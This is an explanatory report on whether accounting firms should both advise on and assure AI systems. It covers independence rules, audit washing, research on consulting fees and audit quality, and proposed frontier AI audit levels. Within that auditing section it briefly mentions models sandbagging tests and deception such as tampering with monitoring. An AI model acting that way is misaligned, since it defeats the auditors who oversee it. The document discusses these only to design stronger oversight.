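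These figures concern financial audits, and the PCAOB's inspectors do not examine stand-alone AI assurance reports. The board has also proposed dropping a requirement that the largest audit firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

Some of the accountants' competitors also face oversight. The UK Accreditation Service checks certifiers such as BSI, and a consortium that includes professional bodies will write a code of ethics for British AI assurers, as BCS's *AI assurance* explains. Researchers would need to compare the faults that accountants and other providers miss to find out whether the oversight of accountants leads to better AI assurance. There are probably too few formal reports so far for a good comparison.

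### Whether existing rules are enough

The firms' third argument is that the rules already deal with the self-review threat. In July 2026, on the anniversary of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the Center for Audit Quality called the Act's independence requirements a "cornerstone of audit quality" in *How Independence Continues to Anchor Trust in the Capital Markets*. It described a system of safeguards shared among companies, audit committees, regulators and the firms themselves.

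If that system works, a full split would mostly prevent engagements in which the firm would not be reviewing its own work. A firm that advised one bank on AI governance could no longer assure an unrelated bank's lending model. The second bank would lose a knowledgeable supplier without gaining any independence. CA ANZ and ACCA add that most of the non-audit fees British firms earned between 2015 and 2017 came from companies they did not audit.

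Some people outside the accounting firms agree. The Governance Institute of Australia, whose members work in governance and risk, called structural separation a last resort. It warned that the costs could outweigh the benefits and that large companies could lose access to international audit networks (Santhebennur, 2026, *Governance body opposes structural separation at the big four*).

The British fee figures are less reassuring for AI assurance than for financial audits. The bans for audit clients don't cover the companies that buy most of a firm's advice. Those companies can still buy AI assurance from the same firm, so more depends on general assurance standards and the firm's own judgement. Accountants may also end up running the controls they would otherwise test, and a firm cannot independently test a control it operates for a client. Cobey, who wrote a series of AI reports for CPA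 Canada with the AICPA, said in *The Trust Problem with AI* (2026) that accountants were "perfectly positioned to design and operate" real-time monitoring of AI agents.

Australia's assistant treasurer, Daniel Mulino, raised a different problem in an interview published by the Australian Treasury (2026), saying that confidential information was "being misused across different parts of the firm". Rules against self-review do not prevent this, because a consultant can misuse confidential information from a colleague without reviewing anyone's work.

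Jha (2026), in *Australia considers tougher oversight and possible break up of 'Big Four'*, reported that one of the Treasury's options would bar a firm from selling both audit and non-audit services to the same client. The Treasury calls this operational separation, a term that has a different meaning in Britain. The Australian Shareholders' Association's *Submission to Treasury Regulation of accounting auditing and consulting firms in Australia* (2026) asks for a clear list of prohibited services, and for stronger separation where firms cannot manage their conflicts. Santhebennur (2026), in *It's time to 'break up' the big 4, thinktank says*, reported that the Australia Institute, a think tank, wants the government to split the firms in two.

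Deloitte Australia (2026) told the Treasury that trust depends on a firm's culture, governance and monitored internal controls as well as on independence rules. This implies a firm could stop the misuse of information without splitting up, though outsiders would have to trust controls they cannot see.

The US auditor independence rules that the firms rely on may change. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, is reviewing them, partly because of AI and private equity investment in accounting firms. He denies planning to relax them, according to Ho's *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*. Hohl said in the Center for Audit Quality's *Conversation with SEC Leaders* that the SEC will not propose new rules before 2027. Posner, quoted by the law firm Cohen Milstein, argues that the rules should be stronger because the Big Four's consulting arms have grown.

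Evidence could show how often firms break the current rules and how much expertise would be lost in a split, but legislators would still have to decide how much of that expertise to give up to reduce the risk of bias.

### Whether supply can meet demand

The supply argument is that demand is rising while skilled people are scarce, two claims that the firms and professional bodies usually make separately. CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025) reports that the organisation's Melissa Robertson sees growing demand from "major players", while many accounting firms are still only exploring the service. Marc Bena, chief technology officer for audit at PwC UK, said in *PwC to provide assurance for AI systems to clients* (2025) that companies were developing AI products but hesitating to deploy them, and that independent assurance could give them the confidence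 to do so. Miller told the ICAEW conference that no university course taught the necessary skills and that people had to teach themselves.

A shortage could affect large companies first. The Big Four audited 96% of Australia's 200 largest companies in 2022, according to Jha. Suppose Deloitte audits the bank with the lending model, KPMG advises it on AI governance and EY runs the model. If the law barred all three from assuring the model, PwC would be the only Big Four firm left, and it might have a conflict of its own.

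Yet a firm barred from assuring one bank's model could still assure another's. Even a full split would leave the same specialists in the market, working for two companies instead of one. Britain also has hundreds of other suppliers, although much of what they sell is advice.

The evidence of demand is also ambiguous. In the Center for Audit Quality's spring 2026 survey, nearly 90% of audit partners described their largest client's AI governance as developing or early-stage, and only 6% called it advanced. Companies at an early stage may need advice before assurance, because a practitioner cannot test controls that do not yet exist.

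The professional bodies reply that a long list of suppliers does not guarantee enough competent and independent ones. But if assurance is scarce, excluding other providers, as CalCPA proposes, would worsen the shortage unless their work is too poor to rely on. Regulators could check for a shortage directly by collecting data on fees, waiting times and the number of bids for each AI assurance contract. Comparing countries with different independence rules would help show whether the rules caused any shortage.

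### Assurance that companies buy before the law requires it

Academic work supports part of the firms' case. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that insurance, auditing, purchasing standards and investors' checks can push companies to reduce AI risks alongside regulation. It argues that voluntary assurance can change companies' behavior because buyers and investors pay less for what they cannot assess, but it does not defend firms that sell both advice and assurance.

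They express this as a risk-adjusted value, RAV = E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the standard deviation, which measures how widely returns may vary, and λ is how strongly the investor dislikes that uncertainty. Suppose a buyer with a λ of 0.5 expects the bank's loans to return £10m, with a standard deviation of £6m. The loans are worth £7m to that buyer. If an assurance report on the lending model reduces the standard deviation to £4m, their value rises to £8m. If the bank could raise its price by the full £1m, it would gain from any such report that cost less than that, even if no law required one.

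Their main example of an audit is Zoom, which hired the security firms Trail of Bits and NCC Group when its video service came under scrutiny during the pandemic, and then strengthened its encryption. Zoom was already under public pressure, so the case does not show how much the outside reviews contributed to the change. Neither reviewer was an accounting firm, so the example is better evidence for outside scrutiny than for the multidisciplinary model.

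The paper's mathematics also shows when companies would avoid assurance. λ can vary with how much less outsiders know than the company, and enthusiasm for AI can make poorly informed investors too relaxed about risk. If missing information had lowered the loan buyer's λ from 0.5 to 0.3, the loans would have been worth £8.2m without a report. A report that restored λ to 0.5 and reduced the standard deviation to £4m would lower their value to £8m. The bank would then lose money by buying assurance when the buyer most needed it.

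Moreira Tomei and colleagues accept that markets alone cannot protect society, and they propose standard disclosures about AI so that outsiders can compare companies. Miller expects that insurers may refuse to cover some AI losses unless a company meets their conditions, which could include particular kinds of assurance.

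## The case for separating advice from assurance

The firms' case assumes that professionals who follow the rules can judge a client fairly while their colleagues sell it advice. Critics reply that the arrangement can bias even honest people. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- Assurance turns on discretionary judgments, which a practitioner can often make in more than one defensible way.
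- A firm's advisory income from a client depends on the goodwill of that client's managers.
- Such income often biases people without their knowing it, so disclosure and good intentions do not remove the bias.
- Therefore, different firms must do the advising and the assuring.

### Judgment and goodwill

Even a numerical test leaves room for judgment. New York City's law on AI hiring tools requires employers to publish impact ratios, which divide the rate at which a tool selects people from one group by the rate for the group with the highest rate. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by practitioners who carry out these audits and also work as consultants, says that the company must define the tool, choose the data and decide what counts as selection, and that the auditor must judge whether those choices are reasonable.

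Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job. The employer interviews 50 of the men and 45 of the women, then hires 10 men and 6 women. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9 if selection means an interview and 0.6 if it means a job. An auditor inclined to accept the 0.9 could correctly point out that managers, not the AI tool, made the final choice.

Written rules reduce this discretion but don't eliminate it. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which draws lessons for AI auditing from other kinds of inspection, cites a study in which food safety inspectors saw the same conditions but disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. It also reports that Belgian auditors made fewer errors after their standards became more rule-based, but that very detailed standards can encourage box-ticking. The premise about discretion is therefore strongest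 while AI has few settled criteria, and better standards would weaken it.

The premise about goodwill is harder to dispute, since managers who dislike a firm's conclusions can buy advice elsewhere. By 1999, the major accounting firms were earning 66% of their revenue and 70% of their profits from services other than auditing, according to Moore, Tetlock and colleagues in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006). A firm may offer a cheap audit, hoping to sell the client more profitable services later. *Accounting's Big Lie*, a report by the American watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, quotes feedback that PwC partners gave an auditor in 2014: "Build the relationships where the client would never want to leave PwC."

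### Moral seduction theory

The premise about unconscious bias comes from Moore and colleagues, who use the term "moral seduction" for a gradual build-up of pressure on professionals to slant their conclusions, which most of them never notice. Psychologists have found that people with a stake in a conclusion look for evidence in its favour and examine contrary evidence more harshly, while believing they are being fair. An auditor with a valuable client can therefore reach a biased conclusion without intending to deceive anyone.

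Moore and colleagues expect this to happen in steps. In their example, an auditor lets a client use an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules permit. The next year the client goes slightly beyond the rules, and the auditor says nothing, because an objection would cast doubt on the earlier decision. In the third year the auditor approves a clear breach and hopes the client will correct it. By the fourth, the two are covering up the earlier breaches together. In AI assurance, the first step might be as small as overlooking that the risk officer signed off one version of the bank's lending model a day late.

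Auditors mostly approve or reject what managers have prepared, and people accept a biased proposal from someone else more readily than they make one themselves. Angering a client can also hurt the auditor immediately, while a lawsuit may come years later or never, which weakens the firms' argument that fear of liability keeps them careful. A partner's career may depend on keeping one client, even though a large network can survive the loss of almost any client.

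Disclosing a conflict of interest does not solve the problem and can make it worse. Advisers may give more biased advice once the listener knows about their interest, and listeners struggle to judge how far to discount it. If a report on the lending model stated that the practitioner's firm had earned £2m advising the bank, the buyer of the loans could not tell whether to trust the conclusion slightly less or ignore it. Good intentions also fail, because people cannot correct a bias they do not know they have.

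The theory draws mainly on general psychology, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that studies of consulting fees and audit quality had reached conflicting results. If the theory is right, investigators will rarely find a memo proving that a firm softened an audit to protect its consulting income. Moore and colleagues compare this to the difficulty of proving that smoking caused one person's cancer. The analogy is fair, but it means that the size of the bias can be measured only across many audits, not from single cases. The case for separation depends on the bias being large enough to justify the cost.

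Moore and colleagues also distrust partial reforms because, they argue, industries regain their influence once public anger fades and then weaken the rules in ways few people notice. When the SEC proposed limits on auditors' consulting in 2000, 46 members of Congress questioned the plan, and the SEC settled for weaker rules. Enron's chairman also sent the SEC a letter, written by Andersen's lead partner on the Enron audit, that called Andersen's wider role "valuable to the investing public".

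### Audit washing

Writers on AI governance have raised these concerns about AI auditing, which has far fewer rules. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) calls acting as both auditor and consultant a serious conflict of interest that may erode public trust. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes the Big Four's AI audits as "second-party" audits, which contractors carry out with the developer. By that classification, the audits are less independent than the firms advertise.

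The common fear is "audit washing", in which a company uses a weak or narrow audit to make a harmful system look acceptable. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* describes how competition can produce it. Little stops an auditor from making its audits easy to pass, so companies can shop for a favourable opinion. An auditor that adopts strict independence rules risks losing business. New York's law offers little protection because an employer can comply even if its tool performs badly in the audit. These warnings are somewhat more credible because they come from people who sell both audits and advice.

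In *What Today's AI Companies Can Learn from the Fall of Enron*, Winecoff (2024) advises AI companies to keep auditors professionally and personally distant from the staff whose work they examine. Employees of Enron and its auditor, Andersen, had celebrated birthdays and taken holidays together.

Raji and colleagues describe two audits of companies that sell AI hiring tools. HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA, controlled the scope of the audit and managed what the public heard about it. ORCAA reviewed the documents for one job assessment and did not independently evaluate HireVue's data or models. Pymetrics agreed to a "cooperative audit", in which it helped choose the auditors' questions. Both cases show how a client can limit an audit, but they are weak evidence for separating advice from assurance, because a firm that sold only audits could have accepted the same terms.

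Raji and colleagues' evidence on selling other services is more relevant. Private garages testing car emissions were more likely to pass cars that exceeded the limits when the garages had more opportunities to sell the owners other services. Pay consultants recommended higher salaries for chief executives who bought other services from them. But a study of accounting firms' expert reports for takeover targets found the chance to sell other services did not reduce the reports' quality. The effect seems to depend on the type of work, so AI assurance needs its own studies.

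Raji and colleagues propose that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay for the work. They would also create an oversight board, modelled on the PCAOB, that could discipline auditors, make them rotate between clients and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) likewise argues that outside bodies need to govern AI auditing standards to avoid "safety washing".

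### Three strengths of separation

Separation can take three forms. A self-review ban stops a firm from assuring its own work. A client ban stops it from advising any company to which it gives assurance. A full split stops any firm from selling both services, even to different clients. The table applies each rule to a firm that wants to assure the bank's lending model.

| The firm's earlier advice | Self-review ban | Client ban | Full split |
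|---|---|---|---|
| It designed the model's sign-off control | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| It advised the bank only on closing branches | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| It advised only other banks | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

A self-review ban keeps practitioners from defending their own firm's ideas, but the firm can still earn income from other advice to the same client. A firm that earns £3m a year advising a bank on branch closures has good reason to keep the bank's managers happy when it tests their lending model. The critics' concern about income therefore supports at least a client ban, which would stop a firm from selling any advice to its assurance clients. The ban would also have to continue for some time after the assurance work, or the firm could hope to sell advice as soon as it had delivered a favourable report.

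Even a self-review ban affects ordinary practice. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025), which proposes that the government require AI audits, describes a hypothetical insurer whose system charges too much in some parts of town because it relies on old data. The auditor finds the cause, plans the remedy and introduces new controls. Later audits monitor compliance. If the same auditor did those later audits, it would be testing its own controls. Under a self-review ban, it could report the outdated data but would have to leave the remedy to the insurer or another firm.

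A full split needs a further argument. The Project On Government Oversight, which does not endorse the reform, argues that a firm selling tax avoidance schemes to several companies may be reluctant to criticise a similar scheme at a company it audits, even if that company never bought its advice. Similarly, a firm that has sold an AI sign-off rule to ten banks could be reluctant to report that the rule had failed at an eleventh, because the finding would embarrass the firm.

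Published proposals differ in how fully they would separate advice from assurance. Moore and colleagues want a full split, in which auditors perform only audits. The board proposed by Raji and colleagues could impose a client ban. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns developers of the most advanced AI, calls for strict boundaries between assurance and consulting but stops short of a full split, since it still counts accounting firms among the possible auditors.

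The European Union's Digital Services Act, which governs large online platforms, falls between a self-review ban and a client ban because it treats advice related to the subject of the audit as a conflict of interest. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes that officials added a late sentence to the detailed rules saying that a platform's financial auditor should remain eligible to conduct the audit. The paper interprets this as an invitation to the Big Four, and expresses doubt that a firm would readily publish a negative report on a company whose accounts it also audits.

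Two separately owned firms may still share a weakness. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) argues that auditor independence should be graded, because auditors increasingly use the same AI models and tools as the companies they examine. If a bank's developers and its auditor both rely on one model to check code, both could miss the same fault, even if the two firms have no other commercial ties.

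### Competence and supply

Opponents of separation say it would remove the people who know the most. Raji and colleagues call this a trade-off between bias and expertise. An auditor might need a long time to understand the data behind a large platform's housing advertisements, so familiarity helps. But food inspectors who return to the same plants tend to face more social pressure, and sometimes bribes, as well as learning more about the plants.

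How much expertise an assurance firm would lose depends on how strict the separation is. If it were barred only from advising the companies it assures, it could still learn from advising others, and would lose only the inside knowledge of its assurance clients that advising them provides. It would lose more under a full split, although assurers can also develop skill through training. Raji and colleagues cite research in which better-trained supply chain auditors found more violations, and a randomised trial in which training and peer review made food inspectors more accurate and consistent.

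An assurance firm can also hire specialists. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole engagement and subcontract the parts it cannot do. Someone who recently left an AI company could handle a narrow technical task without leading the audit. But *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* warns that subcontractors may soften their findings to win more work, and that a lead auditor may lack the knowledge to supervise them. Subcontracting answers the objection only if the lead auditor can understand and challenge the specialists' work.

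The objection about supply applies differently to a client ban and a full split. Under a client ban, every advisory contract removes a possible assurance provider. The Project On Government Oversight, writing about financial audits, says firms may prefer to keep their consulting contracts rather than bid for the audit. After a full split, the firms' assurance businesses would have no advisory contracts to disqualify them, so the bank could have more choice. But specialists might prefer to work for the consulting companies if those paid better.

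A full split could also make assurance firms more dependent on individual clients. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that independence rules elsewhere often become stricter when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, and that firms with other lines of business can stay below these thresholds more easily. A client paying £8m would provide 20% of the fees of a £40m assurance firm, but only 8% if the firm also earned £60m from consulting for other companies. The larger firm could better afford to lose the client, although the partner in charge of the account might still be afraid of losing it.

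Farley and Lansang expect an industry of AI auditors to grow if governments require audits. Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation by a professional body to government licensing, partly because licensing tends to reduce the supply of a service and has shown mixed effects on quality. They would open accreditation to public interest groups, law firms and journalists. Public interest groups and journalists generally don't sell advice to companies, so they could audit even if advice and assurance were fully separated, provided someone paid them and gave them access to the systems.

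## The case that payment and technical access matter more

Even an auditor that sells no advice needs someone to pay it and to let it examine the client's systems. A third position in the dispute holds that these needs weaken AI assurance more than consulting does. It makes two claims:

- A firm that sells only audits still depends on the client that hires it, pays it and can replace it, so splitting advice from assurance leaves the main pressure in place.
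- A firm with no ties to the client will still miss how an AI model behaves if it reads the company's policies but cannot test the model.

Even if consulting had been banned, Andersen would have had Enron's large audit fee to lose. Supporters of separation can reply that managers can more easily threaten to withdraw consulting work. A listed American company must tell investors when it changes auditors, but it can cancel a consulting contract quietly. That reply is weaker for voluntary AI assurance, because a company can often drop its assurance provider quietly too.

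Without technical access, a practitioner could check the sign-offs on the bank's lending model but not the model's decisions. Access can also give developers influence over evaluators, as payment can. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that outside evaluators need developers' cooperation to see future models, and may avoid findings that could put that access at risk. An evaluator funded by charitable grants can therefore feel pressure from a developer that doesn't pay it.

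### An audit of a leading AI developer

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, sets out how such audits could work. Its corresponding author is Miles Brundage of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing. Other contributors work for METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models, and for the AI Underwriting Company. Some contributors could therefore gain business from the paper's proposals.

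The paper covers developers whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best. It leaves out companies like the bank that only use AI built by others, but argues that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model too. Auditors would examine four kinds of risk at each developer:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks or weapons development;
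- unintended behaviour, such as a system permanently deleting critical files;
- theft of models and data, or tampering with them;
- harms that arise as people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence.

For each risk, the auditor would verify the developer's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, because an accurate report on one product can still mislead. The developer may run a riskier model internally or loosen a filter after the test. It may also protect its public service well but poorly guard its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards.

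The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Its cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Main access | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some internals of key systems; samples of training logs; staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs | $1m or more |
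| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly has black-box access, which means it can query the model and see the outputs, and it accepts much of what the developer says without verifying it. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

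AAL-2 gives the auditor gray-box access, which reveals some of the model's inner workings. The auditor can remove all the safeguards to see the worst the model might do, repeat some of the developer's own tests and check that customers are using the same model it is auditing. It can also look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. AAL-3 adds white-box access, which reveals all of the models' inner workings.

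The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. In January 2026 it judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

An auditor with access to every file and model weight could still run the wrong test and reach an unsound conclusion. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that building tests that reliably measure what assessors intend remains "notoriously difficult". Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

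### Where the position overlaps with separation

*Frontier AI Auditing* draws a strict boundary between assurance and consulting, as supporters of separation want. Legislators could both separate the services and change how auditors are paid, so the two sides disagree only about which reform matters more.

The paper's other independence rules cover people and contracts. Lead auditors could not hold shares directly in the developer, and other team members would have to disclose theirs. People moving between auditors and developers would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor. The fee could not depend on the result, though according to the paper this is not enough, since an auditor may still hope for the next contract.

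However, the paper does not require someone other than the developer to pay for audits until AAL-3, so developers could still pay at the two levels it recommends now. It called for progress on alternatives to developer payment by the end of 2026 but did not choose one, because there was little evidence on which works best. There are also so few frontier developers that auditors may struggle to stay within the usual limits on income from one client. The paper suggests a higher limit may be necessary, which would allow some of the dependence that proponents of the third position warn about.

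### Public bodies and private firms

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared four types of auditor in *Public vs Private Bodies*. The table lists the characteristics they expect each type to have, based on earlier research on auditing.

| Who audits | Incentive | Resources | Expertise | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | Faces public scrutiny | Slow to adjust | Grows if the public cares about the risk | Legal powers and security clearances |
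| Firm appointed by a public body | Good work wins reappointment | Slowed by tendering | Specialist | Depends on clearance |
| Firm chosen by the developer | Leniency wins reappointment | Flexible | Specialist | Depends on clearance |
| Developer's own staff | Serve the company's interests | Available at once | Know the product | Internal |

They then studied nine existing inspection regimes, most of them American. Public bodies tended to do more of the inspecting where the risks to outsiders were serious and uncertain, checking was costly and the information was sensitive. For example, government inspectors are heavily involved in aviation safety and in cybersecurity at nuclear plants, while private auditors do most checks on radio devices.

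Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in gray-box and white-box tests for critical risks, such as threats to national security. Private firms, under public oversight, could run black-box tests and audit governance and security. The study describes how governments have divided the work, but it does not measure which arrangement produces better audits.

*Frontier AI Auditing* gives private auditors a larger role. It argues that governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with new models, and that leaving audits mainly to private organisations prevents one institution from gaining too much power over AI. Under its proposal, public bodies would still set minimum standards and punish negligent auditors, and governments would take part at AAL-4. The main disagreement is over who should run the deepest tests before AAL-4.

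Some developers have moved towards supporting compulsory testing. In 2024 Anthropic argued for developing a testing regime gradually. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests by qualified third parties and for powers to block the release of unsafe models, according to *SB 813* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

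### Other ways to pay and appoint auditors

Under pooled payment, developers or taxpayers would put money into a fund that pays the auditors. Anthropic's 2026 policy framework suggests government or pooled funding so that evaluators do not depend financially on any one developer. The sums would be modest. An AAL-2 audit costing $1m would take 0.2% of the revenue of a developer earning $500m a year. The main difficulty is deciding what each audit is worth, since a fund that pays too little will get superficial work. And if developers still choose their auditors, a lenient firm would win more of the fund's money.

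A regulator could close that gap by assigning the auditor. Researchers tested assignment together with pooled payment in an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. The regulator would need enough expertise to match auditors to systems, tendering could cause delays, and a developer would have to reveal its secrets to a firm it had not chosen. Assignment would not remove consulting conflicts. Stein and colleagues note that many publicly appointed auditors also work as consultants, which is a reason to combine assignment with separating auditing from consulting.

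The nearest American proposal, the Great American AI Act, goes no further than licensing. Under this discussion draft, which two members of Congress released in June 2026, a federal centre would license "independent verification organizations", set their conflict-of-interest rules and discipline them. Large frontier developers would have to hire one twice a year. Licensing can exclude incompetent auditors, but developers could still pick the most accommodating licensed firm.

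Public evaluators don't depend on fees from developers. British and American government institutes have already tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed. The main cost is staff. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of people, while the UK's AI Security Institute has just over 100 technical staff and £66m a year. Public bodies also need a legal right of access, or they too depend on developers' goodwill. The Great American AI Act would give the federal centre the task of evaluating AI systems, alongside the audits by licensed private organisations.

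Insurers could also hire the auditors. An insurer that covers a developer's losses wants an accurate report, because it pays if the auditor misses a fault. But its interest stops at the policy limit. If it has insured a developer for $500m, a $50bn accident costs it no more than a $500m one. Some insurers are excluding AI losses altogether, and *Frontier AI Auditing* expects insurance to work better for everyday operational risks than for the uncertain risks of developing frontier models. It recommends that governments buy only from AI companies that carry explicit cover. None of the three states that passed laws on AI auditors in 2026 appears to have made insurers the buyers of audits.

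### The new laws on AI auditors

Those laws deal more with who may audit and what auditors may see than with who pays. In July 2026 Illinois became the first of the three to require audits of frontier developers, through its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Developers with more than $500m in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the measure.

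The right of access partly answers the third position, but the Illinois audit is mainly about compliance. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and reports whether the developer has substantially followed the law, which includes following its own published safety framework. An auditor could do much of that from documents and interviews. The work would suit accounting firms, which already test controls, but it would be less suited to revealing a model's hidden abilities.

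California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026 (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and allows only those on it to offer or conduct AI audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. According to CalMatters, AB 1405 also bars auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it, and from taking on an audit if another interest would be expected to impair their judgement. A 2025 version of the bill banned financial interests in the audited company, apparently with an exception for payment. Virginia has so far only ordered a study of how to license AI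 auditors.

Under an early draft of SB 813, if a certified system injured someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). This protection would have given developers a stronger reason to seek certification, and also to look for a lenient certifier. The final law dropped it.

Business groups opposing AB 1405 said professional standards and accountability might matter even more than whether an auditor is a third party, and called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". Their objection has some force, because even a well-paid, independent auditor has little to measure a model against without agreed standards. Several California bills, including the state's 2025 frontier AI law, originally required audits, but legislators removed the requirement before passing them.

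OpenAI has endorsed the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent safety reviews of AI models (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, December 2026) describes the Assure Act, which would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models. Auditors stationed inside a developer could see changes that an annual visit would miss. They would also come to know the staff whose work they judge, much like food inspectors who keep returning to the same plants.

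## Evidence on whether selling advice weakens an audit

Outsiders could rarely see how much an American company paid its auditor for other services until 2001, when an SEC rule made public companies disclose the figures. Researchers then began comparing companies that bought a lot of advice from their auditors with companies that bought little. Their studies disagree, but on average they show little or no harm to audits. The evidence is stronger that auditors yield to clients who choose and pay them.

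The first disclosures showed that far more companies bought other services from their auditors than the SEC had thought. The SEC had relied on data suggesting that only about a quarter of audit clients did. In one large sample from early 2001, more than 95% did, and these services made up about half of the average company's bill, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*.

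### Profits that just meet the forecast

Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) used that sample of 3,074 non-financial companies in *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*. They looked for signs of earnings management, in which managers use the freedom in accounting rules to report the profit they want. A strict auditor should allow less of it.

One sign of a weak audit is unusually large accruals, the difference between a company's profit and the cash its operations bring in. A company that delivers £1m of goods in December may record the sale at once, although the customer pays in March. Managers also estimate how many customers will never pay, and an optimistic estimate raises profit. Researchers use a model to predict a company's normal accruals and call the difference between actual and predicted accruals "discretionary". Frankel, Johnson and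 Nelson found larger discretionary accruals at companies that paid their auditors more for other services, and smaller ones at companies that paid more for the audit itself.

They also checked whether profits matched stock analysts' forecasts suspiciously well. Companies with high non-audit fees were less likely to miss the forecast by a cent a share and more likely to meet it or beat it by a cent. MIT Sloan Management Review reported that a typical company's chance of meeting or just beating the forecast would rise by 8% if it moved from the quarter of the sample that spent the smallest share of its fees on non-audit services to the quarter that spent the largest. A third test found no link between non-audit fees and reporting slightly higher profits than the year before.

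The drafters of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act relied on the study, according to *Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality*, a statistical review of this research. But at least three later papers challenged its results. Ashbaugh and colleagues got different results for accruals after adjusting for each company's performance, and found no significant link between fees and meeting forecasts. The adjustment is reasonable, because a fast-growing company may need a lot of advice and also have large accruals, even if its auditor is strict.

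The accounting scholar Jere Francis suspected that politics had helped the critics get published. Francis noted that leading journals rarely publish replications or studies that find no effect, but did so here after the original paper upset "the accounting establishment". This is a reason not to settle the question by counting papers, although it does not mean the critics' methods were wrong.

Larcker and Richardson (2004), in *Fees Paid to Audit Firms, Accrual Choices, and Corporate Governance*, found mixed evidence in more than 5,000 annual observations of companies from 2000 and 2001. Across the whole sample, companies that spent a larger share of their audit-firm fees on non-audit services had larger accruals, much as Frankel, Johnson and Nelson had found. But when they sorted the companies into groups that behaved alike, the link held for only about 8.5% of the sample. These companies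 tended to be small, with few institutional investors and high insider ownership, which are common signs of weak oversight.

Larcker and Richardson also measured how much each client's fees contributed to the audit firm's revenue. This measure can rank clients differently from the share of fees spent on advice. A company that pays £1m for its audit and £1m for advice spends half its fees on advice, while one that pays £10m for its audit and £5m for advice spends only a third but contributes far more to the firm's revenue. Clients that contributed more had smaller accruals, which suggests that auditors were more careful with them. Larcker and Richardson concluded that auditors were protecting their reputations, since a scandal at a large client would do the most damage.

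Larcker told Knowledge at Wharton that legislators should not write a law to stop something "if only a small number of people are doing it". However, a few bad audits can cost investors billions, as Enron's did, and the link appeared at weakly governed companies, where investors had the least other protection. A rule limited to those companies might fit the finding better, but regulators would need to identify them before their accounts went wrong.

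### Going-concern warnings and restatements

An auditor who seriously doubts that a company can stay in business should warn investors publicly in a going-concern opinion. Managers dread this warning because it can frighten off lenders. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant link between non-audit fees and auditors' willingness to issue it. They argued that auditors stood to lose more from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than they could gain by giving in to managers.

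*Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies* also found that non-audit fees made no significant difference to whether manufacturers in financial trouble received a warning. Companies that paid more for their audits were more likely to receive one, perhaps because troubled companies need more audit work.

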